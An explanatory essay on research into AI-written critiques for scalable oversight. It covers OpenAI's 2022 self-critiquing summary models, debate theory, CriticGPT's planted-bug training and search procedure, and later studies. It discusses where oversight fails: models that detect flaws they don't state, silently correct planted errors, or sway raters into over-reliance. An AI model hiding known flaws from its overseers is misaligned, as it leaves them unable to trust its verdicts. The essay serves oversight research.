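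One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, compared with 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They also found that a model is more likely to accept a wrong answer if it resembles the model's own answers.

Their study scored verdicts of "correct" or "incorrect" and ignored the explanations, so it tested discriminators. A person might still learn something from a written critique even when the model's verdict adds nothing. But the bias toward similar answers is a reason to doubt using one network as both proposer and critic. It also limits what the planted flaws can prove, because people wrote the misleading summaries and the critic didn't have to find the kinds of mistakes it was prone to make itself.

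### Rewriting an answer to fix its flaws

If a critique describes a real flaw, it should help the model correct the answer. Saunders and colleagues tested this by comparing conditional refinement, in which the model rewrites a summary using a critique, with direct refinement, which uses no critique. For the larger models, both kinds of rewrite were better than the original summary more than half the time. Small models showed little or no improvement. When they had to rewrite every summary, they did especially badly when given a critique.

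Critiques beat direct refinement only with best-of-N selection, in which the model wrote several critiques and the team kept the one with the highest helpfulness score. Even then, the rewrite won only about 60% of comparisons with the original. *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws* presents this as suggestive evidence, since something other than the quality of the critiques could explain such a small advantage.

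Selection also takes computing power that the model could use in other ways. Writing eight new summaries and keeping the best did about as well as writing eight critiques and using the best. Writing eight direct rewrites and keeping the best may have done better than either. A useful critique could therefore still be a poor use of computing power.

More recent experiments on self-correction give similar reasons for caution. In *RealCritic* (2025), critiquing their own solutions changed most models' average accuracy by between −5.1% and +3.3%. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, gained the most. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared seven methods with asking a model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, with the same limit on generated tokens. No method was reliably better on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. At the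 largest size, two methods that critique and rewrite an answer were 3.6 to 10.1 percentage points worse.

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) reported large gains from combining the two approaches. Their system makes eight attempts at a problem, puts each through four rounds of critique and correction, and then takes a vote. A 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 29.4% with voting alone to 58.0% with the full system. But the same procedure without the critiques reached 55.6%, so most of the gain came from the rewriting. The full system also needed 104 generations per problem, compared with eight for plain voting, and Bilal and colleagues note that their main comparison doesn't equalize total computing power.

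All three studies concern models that correct themselves. Even if a critique is of no use to the model that wrote it, a rater who hasn't read the whole text may still learn something from it.

### Whether the verdicts became more accurate

The assistance experiment counted the flaws raters found, but for RLHF, critiques have to help raters judge accurately which answers are better. A critic that lowered every rating by the same 0.7 points would leave the reward model's preferences unchanged.

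Saunders and colleagues had first tried to show that critiques make raters more accurate. Raters compared summaries with and without critiques, and the team treated the combined judgment of five unassisted raters as the correct answer. Critiques written by people made individual raters significantly more accurate, but the model's critiques produced only small improvements, within the range of noise. Raters worked faster with help, but measuring accuracy required far more labeling, and the team gave up on the experiment.

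The null result is hard to interpret because the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit and the standard was imperfect. If all five unassisted raters overlook the same flaw, a rater who notices it with help counts as wrong.

Saunders and colleagues listed the lack of ground truth as a limitation of the whole project. Raters might trust the model's critiques too much, and a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a good critique of a poor one. Two raters comparing the same summaries agreed about 75% of the time, and they agreed no more often when comparing critiques. This casts some doubt on the assumption that critiques are easier to judge than answers, although deciding which of two critiques is more helpful differs from deciding whether one is true.

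They also admitted that some of the additional flaws were nitpicks. Later models have had the same problem. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at the AI conference AAAI-26, where authors and committee members preferred AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria. But they also thought the AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues, and 49.4% agreed that the AI had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

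The task was easy. OpenAI estimated that a person needs about ten minutes to evaluate a summary, and anyone who doubts a critique can check the text. Raters who missed a flaw had mostly been careless or stopped reading early. Critics are meant for work where careful reading isn't enough, and helping careless raters is only weak evidence that they can help with such work. Saunders and colleagues described their method as a way of getting raters to be more careful, since the critic had learned from the same group of raters it was helping.

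The researchers added that for some hard questions, the critique may be no easier to judge than the answer. For example, checking a plan to solve climate change raises complex economic questions, which may depend on predictions about the climate. A model may also detect a flaw that it can't put into words. The researchers measured this separately and also ran a small test of two-step debate.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) later measured whether AI help made human raters more accurate, which the 2022 team could not do. They used 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models that careful raters had already checked for accuracy. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, so the team asked people to decide only the 280 cases where it was least confident. On those, people working alone were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker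 60.5%. Combining people's answers on those cases with the fact-checker's on the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3% across all the sentences when people had no help, and 91.3% when they could see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found.

When raters saw the fact-checker's explanation, verdict and confidence as well as the evidence, they relied on it too much and accepted its mistakes. The 2022 raters saw something closer to this, a finished complaint with a score beside it. Their validity figures don't suggest that they accepted a much higher proportion of false complaints, but they could easily check the text. In the fact-checking study, even the evidence alone stopped helping once raters had enough practice.

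## 2022: What the same paper found when it tested debate's own idea

In a two-step debate, the verdict on an answer depends entirely on the critique. If the best objection fails, the answer counts as good. So the critique has to do much more than help a rater notice flaws. In the same 2022 paper, Saunders and colleagues argued from complexity theory that critiques are the right kind of help, measured how much of what a model can detect appears in its critiques, and ran a small test of the two-step game.

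### Why the help should be a critique

The 2018 proposal had matched the length of a debate to a level of the polynomial hierarchy. Saunders and colleagues placed training methods on the same levels, according to what people have to supply:

| Training method | What people supply | What the model learns to produce | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Example answers | Answers like a person's | 0 |
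| RLHF | Judgments of answers | Answers in which people find no flaw | 1 |
| Two-step debate | Judgments of critiques | Answers with no critique that people accept as valid | 2 |
| Two-step recursive reward modelling | Judgments of critiques, and of answers with a critic's help | Answers in which people find no flaw even with a critic's help | 2 |
| Iterative refinement | Edited answers | Answers that people can't improve | 0 |

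Imitation ranks lowest because people can only demonstrate what they can do themselves. Refinement seems to have the same limit, since people write the improvements. Saunders and colleagues thought refinement might still be powerful while the model's computing power was the bottleneck, but expected it to become less useful as models improved.

To get from level 1 to level 2, the judge needs help that the paper describes as "inherently critique-like". At level 2, an answer is good if no recognizable critique of it exists, so people only have to decide whether a particular critique is valid. At level 3, a model would critique the critiques, and people would judge that second round.

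Debate and recursive reward modelling reach the same level in this scheme, but the verdict on the critique determines the verdict on the answer only in debate. The argument also assumes that the critic can state every flaw that matters, and the paper's measurements are relevant to that assumption.

### Three abilities on one scale

Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to write good answers, to detect flawed ones, and to explain the flaws to a person. To put these on one scale, they used detection and explanation as ways of choosing between two answers:

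- **Generator:** the model writes an answer, and nobody chooses.
- **Discriminator:** the model writes two answers and keeps the one it considers less likely to have a flaw.
- **Critique:** the model writes two answers and a critique of each. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how severe the flaw is, and the answer with the less damaging critique is kept.

Raters can then compare the chosen answer with an ordinary one from the same model. The critique-discriminator gap is the discriminator's result minus the critique's. A positive gap means the model is better at detecting bad answers than at explaining what is wrong with them.

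Even a perfect chooser wins only 75% of these comparisons. Call the two answers A and B, and let A also serve as the ordinary answer. Half the time A is better, so the chooser keeps it and ties with itself, which counts as half a win. The other half of the time the chooser keeps B and wins:

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75

With N answers to choose from, the highest possible win rate is 1 − 1/(2N). Choosing at random gives 50%, and picking the better of two answers with probability *p* gives 0.25 + *p*/2. If the discriminator picks the better answer 80% of the time and the critiques lead to it 70% of the time, their win rates are 65% and 60%. A 5-point gap in win rate therefore represents a 10-point gap in how often they choose correctly.

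When answers are simply right or wrong, the ceiling on the win rate is lower because the two answers are often both right or both wrong. If a model is right 60% of the time, always picking the better of two answers raises its accuracy to 1 − 0.4² = 84%. Its win rate is then (1 + 0.84 − 0.60) / 2 = 62%.

When its accuracy is measured directly, a discriminator could get many verdicts right just by recognizing hard questions, on which most answers are flawed. Having it choose between answers to the same question avoids this problem, because knowing that the question is hard doesn't help it choose.

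### The gaps

The team measured the gaps on summaries, with raters as the standard, and on the four synthetic tasks that a program could check.

| Task | What a critique has to name | Critique-discriminator gap |
|---|---|---|
| Topic-based summaries | Any flaw | Positive, roughly constant across model sizes |
| 3-SAT | A condition that the answer fails to meet | Positive |
| Adding six-digit numbers | A wrong digit and its correct value | Negative |
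| Reading comprehension | A wrongly answered question and the right answer | Negative |
| Alphabetizing words | A missing or extra word, or two neighbors in the wrong order | Negative |

Choosing by discriminator or by critique almost always beat not choosing, except when a model couldn't do the task. On summaries, both methods improved as models grew, and the discriminator remained better. The gap between the two methods may have shrunk with model size on most of the synthetic tasks, but it tended to grow on reading comprehension.

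In a 3-SAT problem, the model has to set variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. In the paper's example, the condition "not g, or f, or a" fails because the answer makes g true and both f and a false. This flaw is easy to put into words, yet the models were better at detecting that an answer failed than at naming a failed condition. A positive gap can therefore appear even when a flaw is easy to explain, because the model may have failed to locate it.

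For summaries, better critiques narrowed the gap. Having the model write eight critiques and show the person the one it rated most helpful worked better than having it write only one. Showing all eight worked better still, but even that seemed to fall short of the discriminator.

OpenAI concluded in its announcement that the models knew about some problems that they "can't or don't articulate". But a discriminator can also be right for reasons unrelated to a flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggested that it might recognize a rater's writing style and guess that this person's summaries tend to be worse. Raters' judgments also served as the standard for summaries, though the assistance experiment had shown that raters miss flaws.

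Leike (2022), a member of the team, found the result fairly encouraging. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he called the gap "surprisingly small" and reported that the team had since struggled to reproduce it cleanly in toy tasks or on a code dataset made for the purpose. He still found it worrying that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

### How a checker can put the critic ahead

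A negative gap arises from how the two abilities are measured, even though a model that can name a flaw should also be able to tell that there is one. Somebody checks each critique before it counts, but nobody checks the discriminator's answer in this way, so only the critic can try out a complaint it has little confidence in.

If a model says that 505,579 + 900,050 is 1,505,629, a valid critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. Suppose that one of two answers to such a problem is wrong, and that the critic finds a real error in it 60% of the time. The rest of the time its complaint is nonsense. The checker rejects nonsense complaints and any complaint about the correct answer. The critiques then identify the correct answer 60% of the time, and guessing is right in half of the remaining 40%. The total is 80%, so this critic does as well as a discriminator with 80% accuracy.

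Guessing works especially well when there are few possible complaints. In the paper's reading-comprehension example, an answer covers two questions with four options each, so there are only six ways to say that one of its choices should have been a different option.

Saunders and colleagues saw this as a real advantage of having a person in the loop, but expected it to shrink as models improve. They suspected, but didn't test, that the discriminator would come out ahead on these tasks if the model's own helpfulness score replaced the checker. Of all the results, the negative gaps best fit the theory of debate, because the checker in these tasks never misjudges a critique.

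They also suggested that writing a critique might help a model discover whether an answer is flawed. Later work supports this. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, had 12 models review short computer-chip designs, each of which was either correct or buggy. By default, the models gave a verdict and then a reason. Reversing the order raised accuracy by an average of 8 points for the three models in a controlled comparison. Telling models to trace the design's logic step by step helped only when the reasoning came before the verdict. *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* applies the same idea by training reward models to write critiques as well as predict scores. A discriminator that also writes critiques is partly a critic, so the 2022 comparison does not directly apply to it.

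### The two-step debate test

In a simple two-step debate, an answer counts as good if and only if a person judges the critique of it unhelpful. Saunders and colleagues tested a version in which the model's helpfulness score replaced the person's judgment. They used pairs of honest and misleading summaries, so they knew the right verdict in advance.

1. The largest model writes N critiques of each summary.
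2. The same model scores every critique for helpfulness.
3. Each summary gets the score of its most helpful critique.
4. The summary with the lower score wins, because the best case against it is weaker.

The alternative was to ask the model directly how likely each summary was to have a flaw and pick the one with the lower probability. This discriminator learned from raters' judgments of whether answers were flawed, much as a reward model does in RLHF.

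Debate became more accurate as N increased, but it never matched the discriminator and appeared to level off below it. Saunders and colleagues concluded that a naive two-step debate probably wouldn't work as well as ordinary RLHF on this task.

The result concerns a simplified version of debate. The critic was not trained to win, and choosing the best of its attempts was a weak substitute for training it against an opponent. No proposer learned to avoid its objections, and no person judged them. Still, the test showed what would happen if a developer used the scores of the helpfulness model available in 2022 as the reward.

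### Nitpicks

Saunders and colleagues suspected that their helpfulness model favored nitpicks over severe flaws, and the critiques they published include examples. One summary explained why Mike Pompeo, then US secretary of state, wanted a narrower view of human rights. The highest-scoring critique of that summary, at 0.730 out of 1, was that "principals" should be "principles", and a rater agreed that it was helpful.

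A summary of coronavirus measures said that a city was using a Navy hospital ship to move people away from places with many infections. A critique pointing out that the article didn't claim this scored 0.779, but another calling the last sentence irrelevant scored 0.892, so the debate test would have used the second critique as the case against the summary.

Under such a rule, an honest summary with a spelling mistake can lose to a misleading one with clean prose. Writing more critiques doesn't solve this, because it also gives the model more chances to find a trivial complaint about the honest summary. Almost any summary has some valid critique, unlike a good answer in the complexity argument, so a judge needs to know how much each flaw matters.

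The team proposed training a model to predict severity instead of helpfulness. The remedy is sensible and the examples make the diagnosis convincing, but the paper doesn't report whether this change would have let debate catch up.

### Careless raters and misled raters

The choice of task is another caveat, because most of the raters' mistakes on summaries came from carelessness. If raters miss a flaw at random in three cases out of ten, a discriminator trained on enough of their judgments can still learn that it is a flaw, but more judgments won't help if they miss it every time.

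Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. Raters would label vulnerable code as sound, and a discriminator trained on those labels would learn to approve it. A critic might describe the vulnerability in a way that raters could verify. The helpfulness model could learn to predict that raters would accept such a critique, even though none of them would have thought of it themselves.

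Summaries therefore gave debate little chance to show an advantage. This is a reasonable but incomplete defense of debate, because the paper has no experiment in which debate corrected raters who were systematically wrong.

The paper suggested a synthetic test that would favor debate if the theory was right. In the problem 2QBF, one player sets some true-or-false variables, an opponent sets the rest, and the question is whether the first player can make a formula true whatever the opponent does. Checking whether a particular reply by the opponent makes the formula false is quick, but knowing that no reply does is hard, so a model could learn to judge critiques much more easily than answers. Addition and reading comprehension lack this structure.

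They also thought that larger models might make debate work. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that in 2026 experiments on code and logic, most of debate's benefit to the judge came from the critic's first message.

### Why helping a person was easier to start with

The helpfulness score determined the verdict in the debate test. In the assistance experiment, which did show a benefit, it determined only the order of the critiques, so raters could ignore a comment about spelling and act on one about a false claim.

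Saunders and colleagues concluded that debate might be harder to implement at first than recursive reward modelling because it needs a robust helpfulness model. If a person read several critiques instead, researchers could see early signs of success even when many were poor.

Another measurement suggests that critiques would have been a fragile reward. Using critiques to choose the best of four answers worked better than using them to choose the best of two. Choosing from eight may have worked worse than choosing from four, although the results were noisy. If a measure of quality is sound, more answers to choose from should help. A decline would suggest that some answers do well because the critic misses their flaws, and reinforcement learning searches for such answers much harder than a choice among eight does.

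This argument supports starting with assistance, but it doesn't show that assistance remains better once critics are good, or that it gives the critic as strong a reason as debate does to look for the worst flaw. The argument also relies on raters ignoring bad critiques, which is harder when they can't check the text themselves.

### Flaws that a model can't put into words

People can tell a cat from a dog at a glance but may struggle to say why a particular photo of a cat doesn't show a dog. A model's judgment of an answer may similarly rest on many weak statistical clues, none of which would convince a rater.

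Debate and assistance both fail in this case. A debate judge hears no valid objection and has to approve the answer, and an assisted rater, with nothing to check, will probably approve it too. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that their whole approach assumes reasoning can be put into words. They warned that the gap might remain large despite much effort, and that such flaws could be a core difficulty of alignment.

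The discriminator could still give the answer a low score, so a developer might be tempted to use that score as the reward and skip the explanation. "Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" describes this as risky because people have little insight into how such a discriminator will behave on new kinds of work. For long tasks, the true outcome may also be expensive to observe, which tempts developers to train on a proxy. A critique at least lets a person see the reason for the verdict.

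More recent studies disagree about how often models fail to explain the bugs they detect. Mahmud found that models identified the real defect in 94% of their correct "buggy" verdicts, and the strongest models almost always did. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained only 41% of them. This suggests that capable models have little trouble explaining the bugs they detect, at least in designs of up to 134 lines. However, other models judged most of the explanations with access to the correct design, and a person without it might be harder to convince.

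*Inside-Out* (2025) also looked for knowledge that models have but don't reveal in their outputs. A method that read three models' internal states ranked answers to factual questions better than any of the methods that used only their outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%.

Part of such a gap can come from how researchers read the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It said yes every time, though only half did. But the probabilities behind its answers ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a classifier that read its internal states. Requiring a higher probability before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model 13 times larger, the classifier's advantage almost disappeared.

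The 2022 discriminator compared its scores for two answers, so a badly placed threshold can't explain why it did better than the critiques. But even when the scores rank the two answers correctly, they give the rater no reason to believe the ranking.

Some models correct an error without mentioning it. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic mistakes such as 3 + 4 = 6 in models' written reasoning. On grade-school problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models left the mistake uncorrected in their reasoning but still gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases. They corrected it openly in fewer than 6%. When the models made their own mistakes, they recovered silently in at most 1.9% of all problems. Nobody asked the models for a critique, so they may have been able to name the error if asked.

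Training may help with that. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an observer trained to answer questions about an assistant that shares its weights. When neither used reasoning before answering, the observer did better on average than existing oversight methods. With reasoning, it only roughly matched a separate model that read the assistant's transcripts. The researchers also compared the observer with two larger models trained on the same data, and took the result as evidence that shared weights give it privileged access to the assistant. This supports the 2022 decision to use one network as both proposer and critic, although Lu and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers that resemble their own.

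## 2024: CriticGPT, a critic trained to find bugs in code

CriticGPT, which OpenAI presented in June 2024, was partly an attempt to get better human judgments of critiques. The summary critic of 2022 had learned to imitate critiques that people wrote. Rewarding a critic for good critiques might improve it further, but raters then have to recognize a good critique. The helpfulness model of 2022, which learned from raters' judgments, had seemed to prefer nitpicks. McAleese and colleagues paid people to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The same people then rated critiques of that code, so they already knew one bug that a good critique had to mention.

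CriticGPT belongs to the GPT-4 family. Its critiques consist of comments, each attached to a quotation from the answer. Nearly all the questions and answers came from the data OpenAI used for ChatGPT's RLHF. The team selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each. These blocks were short, averaging 300 to 400 tokens.

The team chose code partly because reported problems are easier to verify in a program than in a conversation. OpenAI also planned to have AI systems do alignment research, which involves a lot of programming.

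### A critique of the `/safedir` function

The function that should open only files in `/safedir` comes from a security experiment in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). In the experiment, 47 people worked on this and other tasks, and 33 of them could use an AI assistant. The assistant often suggested checking only whether the path starts with `/safedir`. Four of the 33 wrote a secure function, compared with four of the 14 who had no assistant. With so few people, that difference could be due to chance, but the faulty check was a common mistake.

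GPT-4 relied on the same check, although its function did block `..`. CriticGPT had three complaints:

| Code that the critic quoted | Complaint | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| The comparison with `/safedir` | Symbolic links and similarly named directories get around it; `os.path.commonpath` would be safer | Yes, on both counts |
| The line that opens the file for reading | Some users may need to write, and opening files without a specific mode could be a vulnerability | Hardly; the user didn't ask to write, and the code does specify a mode |
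| The lines that catch any other error and print it | The message could expose sensitive details, and catching errors so broadly could cause undefined behavior | Reasonable advice on style, but overstated as a security risk |

Perry and colleagues counted a solution as secure only if it blocked both `..` and symbolic links, so the first comment correctly identifies what GPT-4's function lacked. The suggested repair, `commonpath`, compares the two paths as text and doesn't follow links, so swapping it in without other changes would fix the problem of similar names but not the problem of symbolic links.

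The critique ends with the claim that all these issues "must be addressed", as if the vulnerability and the choice of file mode were equally serious. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated some of these complaints. OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), shows only the first comment.

Anyone can dismiss the complaint about file modes by rereading the request, but other false complaints are harder to rule out. CriticGPT also reviewed an encryption function that a participant in the security experiment had written. It correctly identified a bug: the function discarded the authentication tag, which lets the recipient detect tampering. Another of its comments was that the program imported its encryption library under the wrong name. McAleese and colleagues say that at least one of the comments on this function is hallucinated. It is presumably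 the one about the name, but a rater would need to know how the library is packaged to confirm that.

### How contractors planted bugs

To measure whether a critic helps, researchers need real tasks that raters struggle to evaluate alone but that have a known right verdict. These requirements conflict, because if people can't evaluate an answer, nobody knows the right verdict. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) described a way around this that he credited to William Saunders. Researchers subtly damage a real answer, show people either the original or the damaged version, chosen at random, and test whether people with help are better at finding the flaw.

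The misleading summaries of 2022 had already served this purpose in testing. McAleese and colleagues used planted flaws for training as well, and called the procedure tampering. It had four steps:

1. A contractor receives a question and ChatGPT's code, and edits the code to introduce a subtle bug.
2. The contractor describes the bug as if they had just caught it while reviewing someone else's work.
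3. The contractor runs a critic on the altered code. If the critic finds the bug too reliably, the contractor tries a trickier one.
4. The contractor rates and ranks four critiques of the altered code. Models wrote three of them, and the fourth consists of the contractor's own description.

In the paper's illustration, a user wants a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists. Here are the correct version and the tampered one, in slightly different notation:

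```python
def n_lists(n):
    return [list() for _ in range(n)]    # correct

def n_lists(n):
    return [list()] * n                  # tampered
```

The second version creates one list and refers to it *n* times, so if a program adds "milk" to the first list, "milk" appears in all of them. The code seems to work because, like the first version, it returns *n* empty lists. The contractor's note explains the bug. A critique has to mention the shared list to count as catching it, so just calling `n_lists` a vague name isn't enough.

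Under the rule in step 3, a bug qualified only if the critic missed it in at least one of three tries. This is a mild filter. If a critic finds a bug with probability *q* on each independent try, the bug passes with probability 1 − *q*³. A bug that the critic finds half the time passes in 87.5% of cases, and even one that it finds 90% of the time passes in 27%. Although the team didn't enforce the rule strictly, it still made the bugs noticeably subtler for both critics and the researchers.

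Over several months of data collection, the team twice replaced the critic that contractors had to fool. Contractors wrote many of their bugs to fool ChatGPT and many others to fool an early CriticGPT, so the training data became harder as the critic improved. The contractors did part of what an opponent does in debate by searching for errors that the current critic missed.

Tampering could leave traces unrelated to the bug. At Leike's talk, an audience member pointed out that a model might learn to recognize altered answers regardless of what had changed. Leike agreed that this could be a problem and considered its seriousness in practice an open question. McAleese and colleagues checked for such traces by training discriminators to tell tampered code from untampered code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. Crude traces would have made the task easy for small models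 too, so the result rules those out, though perhaps not subtle ones.

### Why a known bug makes critiques easier to rate

Contractors answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7:

- Did it point out the planted bug?
- Did it miss any clear and severe problem?
- Did it contain at least one nitpick?
- Did it contain at least one fake problem?
- How concise was it?
- How good was it overall, compared with the others?

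The questions were separate because a critique can be good in one way and bad in another. For example, it might describe a serious bug but also make a false claim, or its remarks might be true but trivial. The team instructed contractors to give higher overall ratings to critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise, and that avoided nitpicks. It compared scores only among critiques of the same code, because people rate more consistently within a task than across tasks.

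Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated ChatGPT code. Without a known bug to look for, they had to work out whether each complaint was true, how much it mattered and whether both critiques had missed something worse. They agreed much more often on tampered code, where they knew the bug, such as a shared list, and only had to look for it in each critique. They agreed more about whether a critique had caught the known bug than about any other attribute.

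McAleese and colleagues give further reasons for planting bugs. Without planted bugs, a confident style can win over contractors who can't judge a critique's substance. Many ordinary answers also have no severe flaw, so comparing critiques of them teaches a critic little about finding such flaws. Collections of known bugs already existed, but the code in them was unlike what ChatGPT writes.

Planted bugs help contractors judge a critique's recall much more than its precision. Contractors know from the planted bug what a critique should have mentioned, but not whether the critique's other complaints are true. They agreed less about nitpicks and hallucinated problems than about the planted bug, so the reward probably trained the critic less reliably to avoid false alarms than to find bugs.

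Contractors also tended to rate their own bug descriptions higher than other people did, though they occasionally considered a model's critique more helpful or more comprehensive than their own. When the team compared finished critics with people, nobody rated a critique they had written themselves.

### Training on the rankings

The published token counts imply that the training set contained about 7,300 tampered answers with three model-written critiques each, and about 5,700 unmodified answers with four each. By these figures, tampered answers made up about 56% of the total, although McAleese and colleagues describe the tampered data as the large majority. Contractors' descriptions of the bugs they inserted averaged 126 tokens, while models' critiques of the same code averaged 310.

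The rest of the pipeline followed ChatGPT's. The team trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall rankings, adding as much of ChatGPT's preference data as the computing budget allowed. They then trained the critic with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model changes in each update. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, but CriticGPT received less fine-tuning, and its PPO prompts were all requests for critiques.

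The reward therefore depended on contractors' preferences, with the known bug as a guide. The critic earned no fixed bonus for finding the bug, and no proposer was penalized when it did.

To see whether tampering mattered, the team also trained critics only on comparisons from unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both planted bugs and bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The researchers suspect that disagreement among contractors produced a worse reward model. The evidence from this comparison is weaker than the evidence for the main results because GPT-4 did the rating instead of humans. Leaving out the tampered code may also have more than halved the training data, which alone could have hurt the critics.

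### Searching for a longer critique

After reinforcement learning, CriticGPT was cautious. It made few complaints, and they were more often right, but it could miss problems that ordinary ChatGPT mentioned. Changing that balance through training would mean training another critic. The team instead wrote a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, that makes the critic look for more problems and uses the reward model to choose among the results:

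1. Start a critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote some part of the code and comment on it. Sample four completions.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end of each, including a last paragraph that quotes nothing, such as a closing remark that the issues need fixing. Add the opening marker again, so that the critic has to find another passage to criticize. Sample four continuations of each.
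4. Score these eight, keep the best two and continue in the same way until there have been four rounds.
5. Look back at every critique from every round and choose one.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 2 × 4 = 8, for a total of 28. With *n* samples at a time, *k* survivors and *d* rounds, the number of candidates is

n × [k × (d − 1) + 1] = 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28

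The final choice is the critique with the highest value of

reward-model score + length modifier × number of quotations

Without the second term, the search would return the critique with the highest reward model score. The length modifier is a bonus for each additional passage criticized. Suppose one candidate has two comments and a score of 1.0, and another has four comments and a score of 0.7. A modifier of 0.1 gives totals of 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. The longer one wins once the modifier exceeds 0.15; at 0.2, for example, the totals are 1.4 and 1.5. The search doesn't add complaints indiscriminately, because a bad enough comment lowers the reward model score by more than the bonus.

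McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave critiques averaging 2, 3, 4 and 5 quotations. Higher settings increased coverage but also produced more false or trivial complaints. Unless otherwise noted, the CriticGPT results below use the setting that averaged four quotations.

When the search used the critics' reward model, it also made ordinary ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive. But those critiques already contained many false or trivial complaints, and the search could not make them as precise as CriticGPT's. With the same four settings, ChatGPT's critiques averaged between 4 and 7 quotations.

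### Results on planted bugs

For comparison, contractors also wrote critiques. They came from the group that rated answers for ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and consult reference manuals, and they took about 50 minutes per critique. They could decline a task but did so only 4% of the time.

Other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to these human ones more than 80% of the time on tampered code that the team had held back from training. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted for a critique both caught far more of the planted bugs than people did, so much of the advantage over people existed before any special training.

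The tampering rule excluded bugs that a critic found too easily and applied no such test to people, so if anything it favored the human reviewers and can't explain the models' advantage. McAleese and colleagues looked through the human critiques and concluded that they were weaker mainly because they had fewer comments, then because the reviewers lacked knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, and then because the bugs were difficult. They were sure that some people could do better than the models, but these contractors were typical of those who rated ChatGPT's answers, and the critic was meant to help such raters.

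The team also trained critics of different sizes to estimate the benefit of the extra training. They extended the trend for ChatGPT and calculated that a model without that training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. They call this estimate naive, and it applies only to the kind of bug CriticGPT was trained on. CriticGPT had learned to ignore many kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

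### Results on ChatGPT's own bugs

A second test set contained mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself. In each case a rater had given the answer a low score and described a clear problem. The team reports how often contractors preferred one critique to another, counting a tie as half a win:

| Comparison | Preferred | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
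| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one, but all three intervals would still lie above 50% if they were twice as wide.

CriticGPT's lead over people is much smaller here than on planted bugs. The paper converts preference rates to the Elo scale used in chess, which follows the same formula as reward models but uses a different unit. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so a preference rate of 80% is a lead of 241 points, and 62.8% is a lead of 91.

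Part of the drop must come from how the team selected the bugs. A person had already caught every one of them, and they were less severe on average than the planted bugs. The test therefore provides little evidence about natural bugs that raters overlook, where a critic would be most useful. Part of the drop may also come from CriticGPT's training, which used mostly planted bugs, if some of its skill does not carry over to natural ones.

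Without the search, CriticGPT could be less comprehensive on these bugs than the ChatGPT of the time, which had received considerably more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training. This second comparison is better evidence that the critique data taught CriticGPT something about natural mistakes.

### Are planted bugs like real ones?

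McAleese and colleagues regarded the difference between planted and natural bugs as a key limitation. A later experiment suggests that it can be very large. Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, collected several wrong programs for each of 127 tasks, so that only the origin of the bug varied. They then asked models to repair them. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

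| Origin of the bug | Repaired without test results | Repaired with test results |
|---|---|---|
| A person planted it in a correct program | 67.7% | 67.7% |
| A person edited a wrong program by gpt-5-mini | 36.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B made the mistake itself | 19.7% | 44.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b made the mistake itself | 17.3% | 50.4% |

A planted bug is in an otherwise correct program, so the surrounding code shows what the author intended. A model that misunderstands the task may write a consistently wrong program, with no line that looks out of place. That would explain why test results helped so much with models' own mistakes and not at all with planted ones. But the experiment measured repair, and a critic might be able to describe a flaw it couldn't fix.

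Planted bugs still allowed a fair comparison between critics and people, since both were given the same code. But the number of planted bugs a critic catches is a poor guide to how many of a model's own mistakes it would catch.

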